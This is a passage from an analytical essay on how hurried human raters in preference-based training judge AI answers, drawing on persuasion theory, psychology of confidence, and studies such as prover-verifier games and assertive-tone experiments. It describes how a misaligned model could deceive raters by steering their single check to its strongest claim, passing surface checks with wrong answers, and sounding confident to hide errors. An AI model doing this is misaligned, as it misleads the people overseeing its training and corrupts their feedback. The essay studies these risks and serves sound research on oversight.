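|---|---|---|
| 200 words | 188 seconds | 91% |
| 400 words | 88 seconds | 83% |
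| 500 words | 38 seconds | 73% |
| 600 words | None | 50% |

Real raters begin judging as they read, so the true decline is probably less steep.

Response times from ordinary annotation work could help test all this. Xing says annotation platforms typically record and could release them. They would need careful cleaning, since a long time may mean that a rater was thinking hard or that she was doing something else. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* raises the same concern about crowdworkers, whose focus varies, and suggests using eye-tracking to filter out unreliable times.

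Evidence about a written answer may also arrive all at once. Suppose a rater needs three minutes to find a cited paper and see that it contradicts the answer. The rater would learn almost everything from that search in three minutes but nothing in two. The formula Φ(d√T) predicts gradual improvement between two and three minutes, so it suits a rater who slowly grows suspicious better than one who must either finish a check or skip it.

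## What persuades a rater with time for one check

A rater who needs three minutes to check a source but has 88 seconds left after reading can't use the source. Including it may hurt the answer, because reading it leaves her less time for everything else. A claim she can judge from the text within seconds still affects her choice. This is the best case for the conjecture that short time favours brief claims that can be checked from the text alone. Under a strict time limit, verifiable detail that she has no time to check takes up her time without making her more likely to choose the answer, so training gives a model no reason to supply it.

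The argument is weaker when some checks are quick, because a rater may have time to look up one figure or test one step. What persuades her then depends on who chooses the check and whether wrong answers can pass it.

### A limit on information alone

An aligned sender has no reason to be brief when the rater's only limit is a fixed number of bits. As Bloedel and Segal explain, the rater can ignore whatever she doesn't need. She will use her capacity on whatever most improves her decision, which is also what the sender wants.

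A time limit weakens the argument that a rater can just ignore extra detail, because she has to glance at a detail before she can decide to ignore it. An aligned model might therefore put the most decisive point first and leave the detail below it for raters with more time.

A misaligned sender has less to convey. In the running example, its best scheme uses only two messages, a pass and a visible flaw, which is few enough for a rater who can take in just one overall impression of each answer. Her limited attention starts to constrain the sender when there are more claims to judge than messages she can absorb.

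*Persuasion with limited communication capacity* (Le Treust and Tomala, 2017) studies this case with a firm that wants investors to approve as many of its projects as possible. Half the projects are good. Investors gain 1 from approving a good project and lose 7 from approving a bad one, so they approve only projects that seem at least 7/8 likely to be good. If there is time to discuss every project, the firm endorses all the good ones and one in seven of the bad ones.

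Now the investors halve the time, so the firm can send only one message for every two projects. It does better by giving each pair of projects a single verdict than by discussing half the projects and abandoning the rest. The verdict is always favourable when both projects are good, favourable one time in six when only one is good, and never favourable when both are bad. With a long list, the firm can do even better by making every message depend on all the projects.

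| Firm's method | Approved, of 1,000 | Bad among those | Good projects rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| One message per project | 571 | 71 | 0 |
| Half the messages, half the projects discussed | 286 | 36 | 250 |
| Half the messages, one verdict per pair | 333 | 42 | 208 |
| Half the messages, upper limit for a long list | 519 | 65 | 46 |

In every row, one in eight approved projects is bad, because the firm always makes the investors just confident enough to approve. The time limit reduces approvals without making them more reliable, and the investors' total payoff stays at zero. By contrast, an attention cost makes approvals more reliable.

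A paired verdict in an AI model's answer might be "both figures come from official statistics". A misaligned sender facing a capacity limit would therefore use brief claims that cover a lot, as the conjecture predicts. But the scheme assumes that the rater knows how often such claims are false and that the sender can't change its rule.

### Brevity without commitment

Without commitment, the misaligned sender in the running example can't persuade the rater. More generally, Ball and Gao (2025) state in *Checking Cheap Talk* that when a receiver can only accept or refuse, and the sender always wants her to accept, no unchecked message can change the receiver's decision.

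Bloedel and Segal find that, without commitment, an aligned sender can at most say truthfully which action is better. In the earlier example, the rater makes fewer errors when she thinks the gap between two answers is 6 than when she thinks it is 2. The sender cares about her decision but not her effort, so when the gap is 2 it would rather tell her that it is 6. She expects this, so she learns no more from "much better" than from "better".

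This explains why justifications might be short even when the sender has no wish to mislead. If a rater can't believe an answer's account of how strong its evidence is, she learns just as much from a bare recommendation. However, the result comes from a model in which attention takes effort, and it assumes that she can't check anything the sender tells her.

### Letting the answer choose the check

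Even one check can make a speaker's claims informative again. In *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion*, Glazer and Rubinstein (2004) model a listener who has time to check one of two aspects of a case. The speaker knows both and always wants the listener to say yes.

For a rater, the two aspects might be the quality of an answer's evidence and the quality of its reasoning. Each scores between 0 and 1, every combination is equally likely, and an answer deserves approval if its scores add up to at least 1. If she always checks the evidence, regardless of what the answer highlights, she should approve when it scores at least 1/2. If she instead checks whichever aspect the answer highlights, she should require a score of at least 2/3.

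| Rater's rule | Approved, of 1,000 | Wrongly approved | Wrongly rejected | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She picks the aspect and requires 1/2 | 500 | 125 | 125 | 25% |
| The answer picks and she requires 2/3 | 556 | 111 | 56 | 17% |
| The answer picks and she requires 1/2 | 750 | 250 | 0 | 25% |

The rater always sees the stronger side of the answer, but she still makes fewer errors if she raises her standard to allow for this. If she keeps her old standard, the improvement disappears and her wrong approvals double. She will probably make this mistake if she doesn't realise that she is seeing the answer's best evidence.

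Glazer and Rubinstein prove that no rule for using one check can bring the error rate below 1/6 here. Their proof compares a sound answer with two flawed ones that each share one aspect with it. Whichever aspect the rater checks, the sound answer looks the same as one of the flawed answers, so her chances of error on the three add up to at least 1.

A single check can also be worthless. Suppose an answer is right only if two numbers match, such as a figure in its text and the figure in its source. If each number is equally likely to be 1, 2 or 3, seeing one of them reveals nothing about whether they match. The rater can do no better than reject every answer, which is a mistake a third of the time. With two aspects, the best rule never errs more often than that.

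Unpredictable checks can reduce a rater's errors. In another of their examples, a model's answer makes three claims, each as likely to be true as false, and deserves approval if at least two are true. The rater asks the model to name two true claims, checks one of those at random and approves the answer if that claim is true. She errs 3 times in 16. If the model could predict which claim she would check, she would err at least 4 times in 16.

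These rules work even if the rater can't commit to them in advance. Glazer and Rubinstein show that when the speaker responds to the best rule in a suitable way, the listener has no reason to depart from it.

### Steering the rater to the strongest claim

Ball and Gao study a similar check from the sender's side. Their sender can point to its k strongest attributes without revealing whether they are good, and the receiver then checks one of them at random. The table shows how this works for an answer with three claims, each true with probability 1/2.

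| What the rater checks | Passes with one true claim | Passes with two | Passes overall | Average true claims in approved answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any claim, at random | 33% | 67% | 50% | 2.0 |
| One of the two strongest | 50% | 100% | 69% | 1.9 |
| The strongest | 100% | 100% | 88% | 1.7 |

An answer with one true claim out of three always passes if the sender recommends that claim and the rater checks it. She may know this and still follow the recommendation, because it also gives her information about the rest of the answer. By Ball and Gao's conditions, steering her to the strongest claim works only if she is willing to approve answers that average 4/3 true claims or fewer. Steering her to one of the two strongest raises that limit to 5/3. A more demanding rater would do better to check a claim that the sender didn't recommend.

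A model could learn to include a true detail that is quick to confirm, such as an accurate quotation near the top of the answer. The detail would mislead the rater only because the claims around it were less reliable. The conjecture doesn't cover this behaviour.

In principle, one check can reveal everything. *Strategic Communication with Minimal Verification* (Carroll and Egorov, 2019) describes a firm that wants to know the sum of a programmer's mathematics and coding skills but can test only one. The programmer names a probability p. The firm tests mathematics with probability p and coding otherwise, and assumes that p is the share of mathematics in his total. A programmer with 0.6 in mathematics and 0.2 in coding should say 0.75. Whichever skill the firm tests, it then infers the correct total, because 0.6/0.75 and 0.2/0.25 both equal 0.8. If he says 0.5, the firm is equally likely to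 infer 1.2 or 0.4, which also averages 0.8, so he gains nothing by lying.

This works because the candidate's reward rises steadily with the firm's estimate. If the firm instead hires anyone whose total appears to reach 1, the honest candidate is never hired and the one who says 0.5 is hired half the time. Ball and Gao note that their own setting, where the receiver can only say yes or no, does not meet Carroll and Egorov's condition for full learning. A vote for one of two answers is also all-or-nothing, so a model can gain from misdirecting the check even if it sometimes gets caught.

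Some evidence suggests that the choice of check matters with real people. In *Communication with Partially Verifiable Information*, Burdea, Montero and Sefton (2020) ran laboratory games based on Glazer and Rubinstein's models and found that outcomes differed significantly depending on whether the sender or the receiver chose what to verify.

A rater without time for even one check has to judge a justification some other way. *Modes of Communication* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 2005) distinguishes communication about the issue itself from cues about how far to trust the sender. In its theory, how much knowledge passes between sender and receiver depends on both the sender's effort to persuade and the receiver's effort to understand. If a timer keeps the rater from making that effort, a clearer argument may help the model little, while cues still work.

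An earlier version of the paper, Dewatripont and Tirole (2004), also distinguishes receivers who must absorb the content to act from those who only assess its merits. Raters mostly assess merits. A rater who approves an answer about a drug doesn't have to take the drug, so she can approve the answer without understanding why the dose is right.

### A rater who can stop reading

The models so far give the rater a fixed opportunity to check, but she may also stop reading partway through an answer. Che, Kim and Mierendorff (2021), in *Keeping the Listener Engaged*, study a listener who can stop listening and decide at any moment. Continuing takes effort from both the listener and the sender, and the sender can't commit to what it will say next.

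Persuasion can fail completely in this model. If the listener expects little from the rest of the pitch, she decides at once. The sender then does best to gamble on winning her over immediately with as little information as possible. Such a pitch isn't worth waiting for, so her low expectations prove correct. If she expects a useful pitch, she keeps waiting, which gives the sender a reason to provide one. As the effort per moment approaches zero, the possible outcomes range from the sender's ideal scheme to full disclosure.

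Something similar could happen in training. If raters expect padding and judge by the opening lines, training improves those lines but not the rest, which gives later raters good reason to stop early too.

What the sender says also depends on how close the listener is to agreeing. If she is nearly convinced, the sender raises objections that would be fatal if true, and her confidence grows as each one turns out not to apply. If she is about to stop listening, it relies entirely on finding striking favorable evidence, which rarely turns up. In between, it may look for both fatal objections and striking favorable evidence, which keeps her confidence steady until it finds one or the other.

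A bold opening claim suits an impatient rater who leans towards rejection, but one who leans towards approval may respond better to a careful treatment of objections, so time pressure alone doesn't determine which style works better. A written answer is also less flexible than a live pitch, because the model can't change its approach as the rater reads, and the rater can skip to the end.

Zhang (2024), in *Receiver Inattention and Persuading to Be Persuaded*, asks what a sender should do when its best pitch takes too long. For example, a founder meets an investor in a lift. Her business is equally likely to be worth 1 or nothing. She asks for 0.6, so he will invest only if he thinks it is at least 60% likely to succeed. With unlimited time, her best pitch would make every good business look promising, along with two-thirds of the bad ones. But ensuring that a good business never looks bad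 takes technical detail, and there isn't time for that during the ride.

Two simpler pitches do fit. Both make 20% of bad businesses look promising. Pitch A does the same for 80% of good businesses, and Pitch B for 60%.

| Pitch | Chance of funding | Share of funded businesses that are bad |
|---|---|---|
| Best pitch, with unlimited time | 83% | 40% |
| A, with one attempt | 50% | 20% |
| B, followed by A if B fails | 64% | 28% |

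Pitch B is weaker on its own, but if it fails, the investor still puts the chance of success at 33%, compared with 20% after a failed pitch A. A second attempt can then persuade him, so a sender that expects to get one has reason to start with pitch B. A model whose answer is judged by a single vote has no second attempt, so pitch A is the better guide to what training would reward.

The short ride halves the share of funded businesses that are bad, which seems to contradict the conjecture, but this result depends on which pitches are short. Suppose a third pitch fits into the ride and makes 90% of good businesses and 50% of bad ones look promising. The founder would prefer it to A because it would win funding 70% of the time, and 36% of the funded businesses would be bad. Time pressure harms the investor in this example if a pitch that lets more bad businesses through is quicker to deliver.

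### How a surface check loses its value

A rater's quick check may work well when she starts using it and badly after a model has trained on her choices. Say that half of all answers are correct, and that she checks whether the reasoning looks orderly and the conclusion follows from the last step. At first, 90% of correct answers and 40% of wrong ones pass. The probability that a passing answer is correct is then

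0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.69

Training rewards answers that pass the rater's check, whether or not they are correct. Nearly all correct answers already pass and most wrong ones don't, so training can raise the pass rate mainly by helping wrong answers pass.

| | Before training on the check | After |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers that pass | 90% | 95% |
| Wrong answers that pass | 40% | 90% |
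| Chance that a passing answer is correct | 69% | 51% |
| Wrong answers that pass, of 1,000 answers | 200 | 450 |
| Rater picks the correct answer over a wrong one | 75% | 52.5% |

(In the last row, she picks whichever answer passes, and guesses if both or neither pass.) The information the check gives her about correctness falls from 0.21 bits to 0.007. Failing the check still counts against an answer, but so few answers fail that she seldom learns anything from checking.

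Some quick checks don't decay like this. If an answer claims that x = 3 solves an equation, a rater can substitute 3 and see within seconds whether it does. Rewording can't make a wrong solution pass, so a model can improve its pass rate only by solving more equations. Suppose that raters occasionally slip, passing 95% of correct answers and 5% of wrong ones, and that training raises the share of correct answers from 50% to 80%. The chance that a passing answer is correct then rises from 95% to about 99%.

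The conjecture therefore groups together two kinds of claim that training affects very differently. A quick check settles whether some claims are correct, such as the solution of the equation, but shows only that others are plausible, such as a derivation that reads smoothly. A rater with little time rewards both kinds, but only the plausible kind can win more votes without becoming more accurate.

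A reference with a realistic title and date looks plausible at a glance. A link that opens at the quoted sentence nearly settles whether the quotation is accurate, though it may not settle whether the source supports the conclusion. How quickly such a check becomes less reliable depends on whether it is easier for the model to pass the check or to get the answer right.

### Models trained against quick checks

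In an early example, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler and colleagues trained models on people's comparisons of summaries, and the models learned to copy text from the source. The researchers suggested that the models may have been exploiting raters' reliance on simple heuristics.

When a summary copies a sentence from its source, a rater can quickly match the two, which proves that the model didn't invent the sentence. The match doesn't show whether the summary covers the most important points, because she has to understand the whole source to judge that.

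Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, tested whether training could make solutions easier to check. They trained a language model, the prover, to solve grade-school mathematics problems, and a smaller model, the verifier, to estimate whether each solution was correct. The prover earned reward for solutions that convinced the verifier, but these had to be correct when it played a "helpful" role and wrong when it played a "sneaky" one. After each round, the researchers retrained the verifier on solutions from earlier provers in both roles.

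The researchers then asked people to judge the solutions under a time limit. People found it hard to evaluate solutions from a comparison prover trained only to get the right answer. When training included the verifier, people judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately as training went on, and the sneaky prover's less accurately. The sneaky prover's errors also became subtler, with GPT-4 rating the individual steps as more correct. This is direct evidence that a model can learn to convince hurried people of wrong answers, although the researchers trained it to do that.

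The helpful prover is weaker evidence about ordinary RLHF because its reward ranked any correct solution above any wrong one, no matter how convincing either was. The researchers could do this only because they knew the right answers. Ordinary RLHF relies on raters' votes, which can favor a convincing wrong solution over a correct one.

Kirchner and colleagues' theory also assumes that the verifier chooses its rule first, expecting the prover to exploit any weakness. Under that assumption, the game has a stable solution exactly when the helpful prover can always give correct solutions that the verifier accepts while the verifier rejects every wrong solution. In basic RLHF, raters also make their choices before the model adapts to them. But hurried raters rarely choose their checks by considering which ones a model could learn to pass.

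Training a model to write checkable solutions made it less accurate, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports that the model trained this way reached about 60% accuracy, compared with 80% for the one trained only to be correct.

Kim and Lee tried to avoid this loss by dividing the work between two models. The solver trains only to find the right answer. The translator rewrites the solution so that a verifier can check it, but must keep the solver's final answer. They used small, older models, with Llama 2 as solver and translator. On 1,024 test problems, the solver was right 57.0% of the time and the translated solutions were right 56.9% of the time. Their version of the original method reached 22.3%. They caution that this version wrote its proofs without reasoning first, which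 could also explain much of the gap.

A translator could also make the solver's wrong answers more convincing. To discourage this, Kim and LeeTake away reward when the solver is wrong and the verifier finds the translation more convincing than average, in proportion to how convincing it is. The penalty requires knowing the right answer during training, as in Kirchner and colleagues' experiment. Retraining the verifier also made it harder to fool. In the second round, a sneaky translator needed more training steps to find wrong solutions that convinced it.

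The translations generally became shorter and more structured over successive rounds, so a solution can get shorter and still pass a verifier trained on deceptive examples. Kim and Lee did not test whether people found the shorter versions easier to check.

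## Third view: hurried raters judge by confidence, length and other cues

On the third view, a hurried rater often votes on cues such as how certain each answer sounds and how long it is. She can pick these up in one quick read, even though she may not know which answer is correct. The first two views assume that she makes the best use of limited attention or time. The third assumes that she follows habits of judgement, such as trusting people who sound sure, and that she may keep following them where they mislead her.

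### Two routes to persuasion

In the 1980s the psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo developed the elaboration likelihood model, a theory of persuasion. When people are able and motivated to think about a message, they are persuaded mainly by the quality of its arguments (the central route). Otherwise they are persuaded mainly by cues such as the speaker's apparent expertise (the peripheral route). A short timer makes a rater less able to think about an answer, and being paid per comparison gives her less reason to.

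In Shelly Chaiken's heuristic–systematic model, from the same period, cues trigger learned rules such as "experts are usually right". Chaiken argued that people can apply these rules and weigh arguments at the same time, and that they make only as much effort as they need to feel sure enough. A rater who starts out trusting a confident answer may therefore stop reading early.

Petty, Gary Wells and Timothy Brock tested what happens when people can't think properly about a message in *Distraction Can Enhance or Reduce Yielding to Propaganda* (1976). Students listened to a recorded message about tuition fees while noting where an X flashed on a screen. The X appeared 0, 4, 12 or 20 times a minute, depending on the group. Half the students heard strong arguments and half heard weak ones. More distraction made the strong message less persuasive and the weak message more persuasive, because it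 interrupted students' agreement with the strong arguments and their objections to the weak ones.

If a timer has the same effect, it narrows the gap between sound and unsound justifications, much as a smaller attention multiplier β would. According to the two-route theories, people also rely more on cues when they examine arguments less closely. Petty and Cacioppo showed this in a 1984 experiment. Students read either three or nine arguments for a new university exam, all of them convincing or all of them flimsy. The number of arguments mattered more to students the exam would not affect, and the quality mattered more to those who might have to take it.

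Unlike those two experiments, Windschitl and Krizan (2005) varied time itself, though they studied judgements of probability rather than persuasion. Their participants estimated their chances of winning imaginary raffles. Someone with 30 of 100 tickets has a 30% chance whether one rival holds the other 70 or seven rivals hold ten each, but a quick comparison with the largest rival makes the second raffle look better. Time pressure made participants rely more on such comparisons.

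### Why confidence persuades

A fully rational rater would ignore a confident tone if the model could adopt it freely. If raters approved confident answers more often, training would make the model sound confident about everything, and its tone would no longer help them tell correct answers from wrong ones. Ball and Gao's result on unchecked messages leads to the same conclusion.

People often trust confidence even when it is excessive. Price and Stone (2004), in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, asked college students to evaluate two fictional financial advisers who estimated the chances that various stocks would rise. One adviser's estimates had about the right level of confidence, and the other's were too extreme. Students tended to prefer the overconfident adviser in all three experiments, and in the two that examined why, the advisers' confidence affected how knowledgeable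 they seemed.

This trust can disappear quickly once people see a confident source make a mistake. Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues (2007), in *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility*, found that an error damaged a witness's credibility more if the witness had been confident about it. In one experiment, as described by the British Psychological Society, participants judged two witnesses to a car accident and at first believed the confident one more. After learning that both witnesses had been wrong about something else they had done that day, participants found the less confident witness more credible.

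MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney (2008) conclude that people assume confidence is a valid sign of accuracy until they have evidence of a source's calibration, which is how well its confidence matches its accuracy. A rater seldom gets such evidence, so she is in the position of someone who has heard the confident witness but not yet learned of the error.

Judging calibration is also harder than noticing confidence, because a rater has to remember how sure a source sounded, find out whether it was right, and compare the two over several claims. In *Accuracy, Confidence, and Calibration*, five- and six-year-olds used both confidence and accuracy to judge whom to believe, but only adults were less inclined to believe sources whose confidence did not match their accuracy.

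According to *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, reflective thinkers see moderately confident advisers as more expert than highly confident ones. Advisers who make several predictions can also seem more expert by lowering their average confidence, if their confidence varies more from one prediction to the next. An answer that expresses certainty about one step and doubt about another might therefore impress a careful reader, but a hurried reader has less chance to notice the difference.

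### Assertive answers and missed errors

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested whether an AI answer's tone changes how many mistakes people find in it. They told several language models to respond either cautiously, as if unfamiliar with the topic, or authoritatively, as if very knowledgeable. Crowdworkers who could not see these instructions then checked each answer for factual errors, and the researchers checked a subset themselves. The table leaves out refusals.

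| Tone requested | Answers in which crowdworkers reported a factual error | Answers in which the researchers found one |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No particular tone | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers ranked the three groups in the wrong order. The researchers found factual errors in assertive answers about twice as often as in cautious ones, but the crowdworkers reported errors in assertive answers less than a third as often. A developer who used these reports to reduce false claims would have trained the model towards the least accurate style.

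Length probably explains part of the difference in true error rates, since the cautious answers tended to be shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong. It doesn't explain why crowdworkers reported more errors in the cautious answers. The true error rates are themselves estimates based on the researchers' own judgements, which the researchers acknowledge were not strictly unbiased.

Hosking and colleagues told crowdworkers to use Wikipedia or Google to check facts, but the pay gave them little reason to do so thoroughly. Workers earned £0.60 for each pair of answers they checked for errors, and the median worker earned over £13 an hour, so a typical pair took less than about 2.8 minutes. In that time they had to read the prompt and both answers and look for seven kinds of error. The researchers did not vary the pay or the time, so we can't tell how many more errors workers would have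 caught by working more slowly.

Crowdworkers may also have let their general impression of an answer affect how they judged individual errors. To check attention, the researchers sometimes showed them an answer that a model had written for a different prompt. Crowdworkers correctly marked these answers as irrelevant. They also reported more factual errors in them, even though their instructions were to judge whether the facts were true regardless of the prompt.

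A separate group of crowdworkers scored overall quality from 1 to 5. Quality scores rose with assertiveness (a correlation of 0.68), and factual errors lowered them much less than refusals did. Better answers may deserve a more assertive tone, so the correlation doesn't show that tone caused the higher scores. But the researchers also found that Llama 2 13B, which Meta had trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than other models whose answers scored equally well. They regard this as only preliminary evidence that RLHF raises assertiveness faster than quality, because the models differed in other ways too.

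### How raters and reward models treat doubt

An answer can sound confident without claiming to be certain. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues compared strengtheners such as "I'm 100% certain it's", weakeners such as "I'm not sure, maybe it's", and plain statements such as "It's" in *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024). They showed 25 people difficult questions about capital cities and only the opening words of an AI system's reply, then asked whether they would rely on the reply or look up the answer. They also gave similar openings to a reward model that other developers had trained on human preferences.

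| Opening | How often people relied on it | Average reward score |
|---|---|---|
| Plain statement | About 90% | 4.03 |
| Strengthener | About 90% | 0.82 |
| Weakener | About 10% | −1.86 |

People treated the plain statement as confident, and the reward model scored it highest. Because the plain statement is also the shortest, this result fits the conjecture about brief, confident claims better than a top score for emphatic certainty would have.

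Zhou and colleagues then looked for the same pattern in the datasets behind the reward model. Weakeners appeared in 5.02% of rejected texts and 4.47% of chosen ones. Raters chose texts with weakeners 9% less often when the alternative was a plain text. Strengtheners were also slightly more common in rejected texts, so raters were biased against expressions of doubt but had no general preference for expressions of certainty.

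These differences are small, and hedged answers may have been worse in other ways. The reward model penalized hedging far more. It scored a plain statement 5.89 points above a weakener, which implies, under the Bradley–Terry formula, that over 99% of raters would prefer the plain statement. But the model was scoring openings with no answer attached, so its scores may exaggerate the penalty it would give the same words in a full reply.

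Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, took answers from a standard test of reward models and added a confidence score to the end of each, either low (0 to 3) or high (7 to 10). Given two copies of an answer that differed only in this score, reward models consistently preferred the copy with the higher score, even when people had rejected the answer. Language models trained with RLHF or direct preference optimization also stated higher confidence than they had before that training.

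This bias in reward models may come from raters' dislike of answers that express doubt, rather than from a liking for high confidence scores. Leng and colleagues note that preference datasets generally lack such scores, so the reward models had to generalise from something else. A small bias in the votes could therefore affect kinds of answer that no rater has judged.

One of their remedies is to retrain the reward model to prefer high confidence on answers that raters chose and low confidence on answers they rejected. On a set of grade-school mathematics problems, training a Llama 3 model this way narrowed the gap between its stated confidence and its accuracy by 6.44 percentage points compared with standard training, and raised its accuracy by 2.73 points. But the method relies on the raters' choices, so if they chose a wrong answer because it was persuasive, the reward model learns to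 favour high confidence in that answer too.

Training a model not to express doubt removes information that people can use. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), researchers added hedges to only the turns where an AI system was wrong. People's acceptance of these turns fell from 59% to 34%, while their acceptance of correct turns fell only from 79% to 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. When the hedges followed the system's own uncertainty, they marked 29 wrong turns and 13 correct ones, and had no statistically significant effect on acceptance. Expressed doubt can therefore help people, but it won't help much unless the model can tell when it is wrong.

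Most of the models in these experiments date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may hedge differently. People's trust in confident language seems to extend beyond those models and English. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025), which tested GPT-4o among other models, reports that people overrely on models in several languages.

### Long answers or short ones

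Length could influence a hurried rater in either direction. A short answer leaves her more time for judging, but a long one can look thorough before she has read any of it. If the first effect is stronger, the longer answer's share of the vote should fall as raters get less time, and if the second is stronger, it should rise.

Comparing answers in pairs favours the longer one. A rater who dislikes reading has already read or skimmed both answers by the time she votes, so choosing the short one saves her no time. She may still choose it because the long one annoyed her or because she never reached its best point. A customer choosing which assistant to use again has a stronger reason to prefer brevity, because her choice affects how much she reads later.

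The evidence mostly shows that raters favour longer answers, up to a point. In Hosking and colleagues' data, quality scores rose with length until answers became repetitive. Crowdworkers reported more factual errors in both the shortest and the longest answers than in medium-length ones. Chatbot Arena's *Does Style Matter?* (2024) reported that length affected votes more than the other style features it measured, such as headings and bold text.

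Longer answers may contain more of what the rater wanted, so preferring them isn't necessarily a mistake. The experiment with three or nine arguments is better evidence that length can work as a cue, because it varied the number of arguments separately from their quality. Hosking and colleagues also cite a 2023 study by Kabir and colleagues, in which people preferred ChatGPT's answers to programming questions over human ones 39% of the time, even though 52% of ChatGPT's answers contained errors. Kabir and colleagues attributed the preference to the wordy, conversational style of ChatGPT's answers.

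None of these studies varied both the length of the answers and the time people had to judge them. In principle, researchers could simply take one answer, add material that doesn't make it more correct, and ask people to compare the two versions under a short time limit and a long one. The existing evidence that raters like long answers counts against the "brief" part of the conjecture, but it doesn't show whether they still like them when time is short.

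Confidence and length can also conflict as cues. A model can avoid hedges by shortening an answer to a plain statement, but it can look thorough only by adding to the answer. Raters who respond to both cues may favour a long answer made up of unhedged claims, which would seem to need less checking than a short answer even though it would take longer to check.

### Adding cues to the choice rule

The simplest way to model a cue is to put it in Xing's default, as in the earlier example of raters who lean towards concise answers. If a confident tone adds a bonus b to the log odds, it can outweigh a quality gap of up to b/β. Less time lowers β, so the same confident tone can make up for a larger flaw even if raters like it no more than before.

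Two-route theories suggest that the bonus itself also grows when people are hurried. The table separates these effects using illustrative values. In the middle column, a hedged answer is better than a confident one by 2. In the last column, the two answers are equally good and differ only in tone.

| Rater's situation | Picks the better, hedged answer | Picks the confident version of an equally good answer |
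|---|---|---|
| Plenty of time (β = 1, b = 1) | 73% | 73% |
| Little time, same cue bonus (β = 0.25, b = 1) | 38% | 73% |
| Little time, larger cue bonus (β = 0.25, b = 2) | 18% | 88% |

Comparing answers that differ only in tone can show whether the cue has become more powerful. If hurrying raters makes them choose the confident version 88% of the time instead of 73%, the cue bonus must have grown. Comparing answers of different quality can't show this, because both kinds of hurried rater now prefer the worse answer.

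Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, change β instead, and call it the rationality parameter. For each recorded choice, a language model acting as a judge estimates the probability D that the chosen answer reflects a cognitive bias. The reward model then uses

β = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(θ − D)))

where θ is the level of suspicion at which β falls to one half and k sets how sharply it falls. In their larger experiment θ was 0.4 and k was 30. A choice with D = 0.2 gets a β of 0.998 and so counts almost fully, while one with D = 0.6 gets 0.002 and hardly counts.

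Their data came from tests of about 30 cognitive biases, excluding stereotyping. One of these biases, which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman demonstrated in an earlier experiment, leads people to think that a woman is more likely to be "a bank teller and active in the feminist movement" than to be a bank teller. The researchers turned each question into a choice between a sound answer and a biased one, and simulated raters who often preferred the biased answer. They trained a reward model on the raters' choices, then used it to train a language model. Before this training, the language model gave the sound answer 42.4% of the time.

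| Biased choices for each sound one | Sound answers after training, β fixed at 1 | Sound answers after training, β lowered for suspected bias |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

Lowering β by the same amount for every choice did not help. With three biased choices for each sound one, the language model gave sound answers less than 2% of the time at every fixed β tested from 0.1 to 1. When three-quarters of raters pick the biased answer, the formula's best-fitting score puts that answer ahead by 1.1/β, so reducing β from 1 to 0.1 widens its lead from 1.1 to 11. The lead reverses only if the sound choices count for more than the biased ones.

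The same argument applies to a β that depends only on the question. If the same answer fools most hurried raters, giving all their votes less weight still leaves that answer ahead. In a smaller experiment with 21 test questions, Horter and colleagues lowered β according to how likely each situation was to cause bias, whichever answer the rater chose. The language model gave sound answers 9.4% of the time, about the same as with a fixed β, compared with 54.6% when β depended on the chosen answer. Horter and colleagues also cite earlier work that adjusts β using signals such as the time spent on a comparison.

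Most of these simulated raters preferred the worse answer, as they would if a default outweighed quality. Horter and colleagues use a low β to decide how much to learn from such a choice, whereas in the first view a low β describes a rater who can barely see a difference.

The method works only when the judge can recognise the bias. It raised the share of sound answers by more than 80 percentage points for each of the 21 biases that the judge recognised over 85% of the time, and by no more than one point for the four it recognised less than 55% of the time. The experiments didn't include real raters under time pressure, or long answers that varied in tone and length. A judge that shared the reward models' bias towards confident language might fail to detect that a vote had depended on it.

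### When following a cue is reasonable

An economist might object that following cues is sensible. A rater with no time to check an answer should use whatever evidence remains, and confidence is often good evidence. *The Persuasive Power of Knowledge* (Pulford, Colman and colleagues, 2018) describes mathematical work showing that deferring to the more confident person is an efficient way to share information when both people want the same outcome.

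They tested this with pairs of students who earned money by agreeing on the right suspect from nine photographs. One student had a good composite picture of the suspect and the other a poor one. The students could talk but not show each other their pictures. As the theory predicts, the better-informed student tended to be more confident and to persuade the other. A later experiment with geometric shapes found similar effects whether people spoke face to face or sent messages, so confidence can persuade through words alone, as it would have to in an AI answer.

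Pulford and colleagues also explain when the rule fails. A used-car dealer may know more than the customer, but his confidence is no reason to believe him, because he wants to sell the car whatever its condition. A model trained to win approval is more like the dealer than the fellow student.

AI models' confidence has nonetheless been some guide to whether their answers are correct. Across the nine models that Zhou and colleagues tested on multiple-choice questions, answers that expressed certainty were correct 53% of the time, and those that expressed uncertainty 32%. Suppose a rater compares one answer of each kind, the two answers' errors are independent, and exactly one answer is correct. If she picks the confident one without checking either, she will be right about 71% of the time.

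Some apparent overreliance can be reasonable. In another of Zhou and colleagues' experiments, people gained a point for relying on a correct answer from an AI system, lost a point for relying on a wrong one and got nothing for looking up the answer instead. During the first 20 questions, people relied on 81% of the system's confident answers, though only 66% of those answers were correct. Someone who couldn't tell which were wrong would still have gained an average of 0.32 points per answer by relying on all of them.

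Hosking and colleagues' results show how judging by confidence can mislead raters. The researchers chose the tone of the answers, and the assertive ones contained more errors than the cautious ones. Confidence is useful evidence when a model's confident answers are more often correct, but training that rewards confidence regardless of correctness weakens that connection. Rewarding any other surface cue has the same effect if models can learn to produce it in wrong answers.

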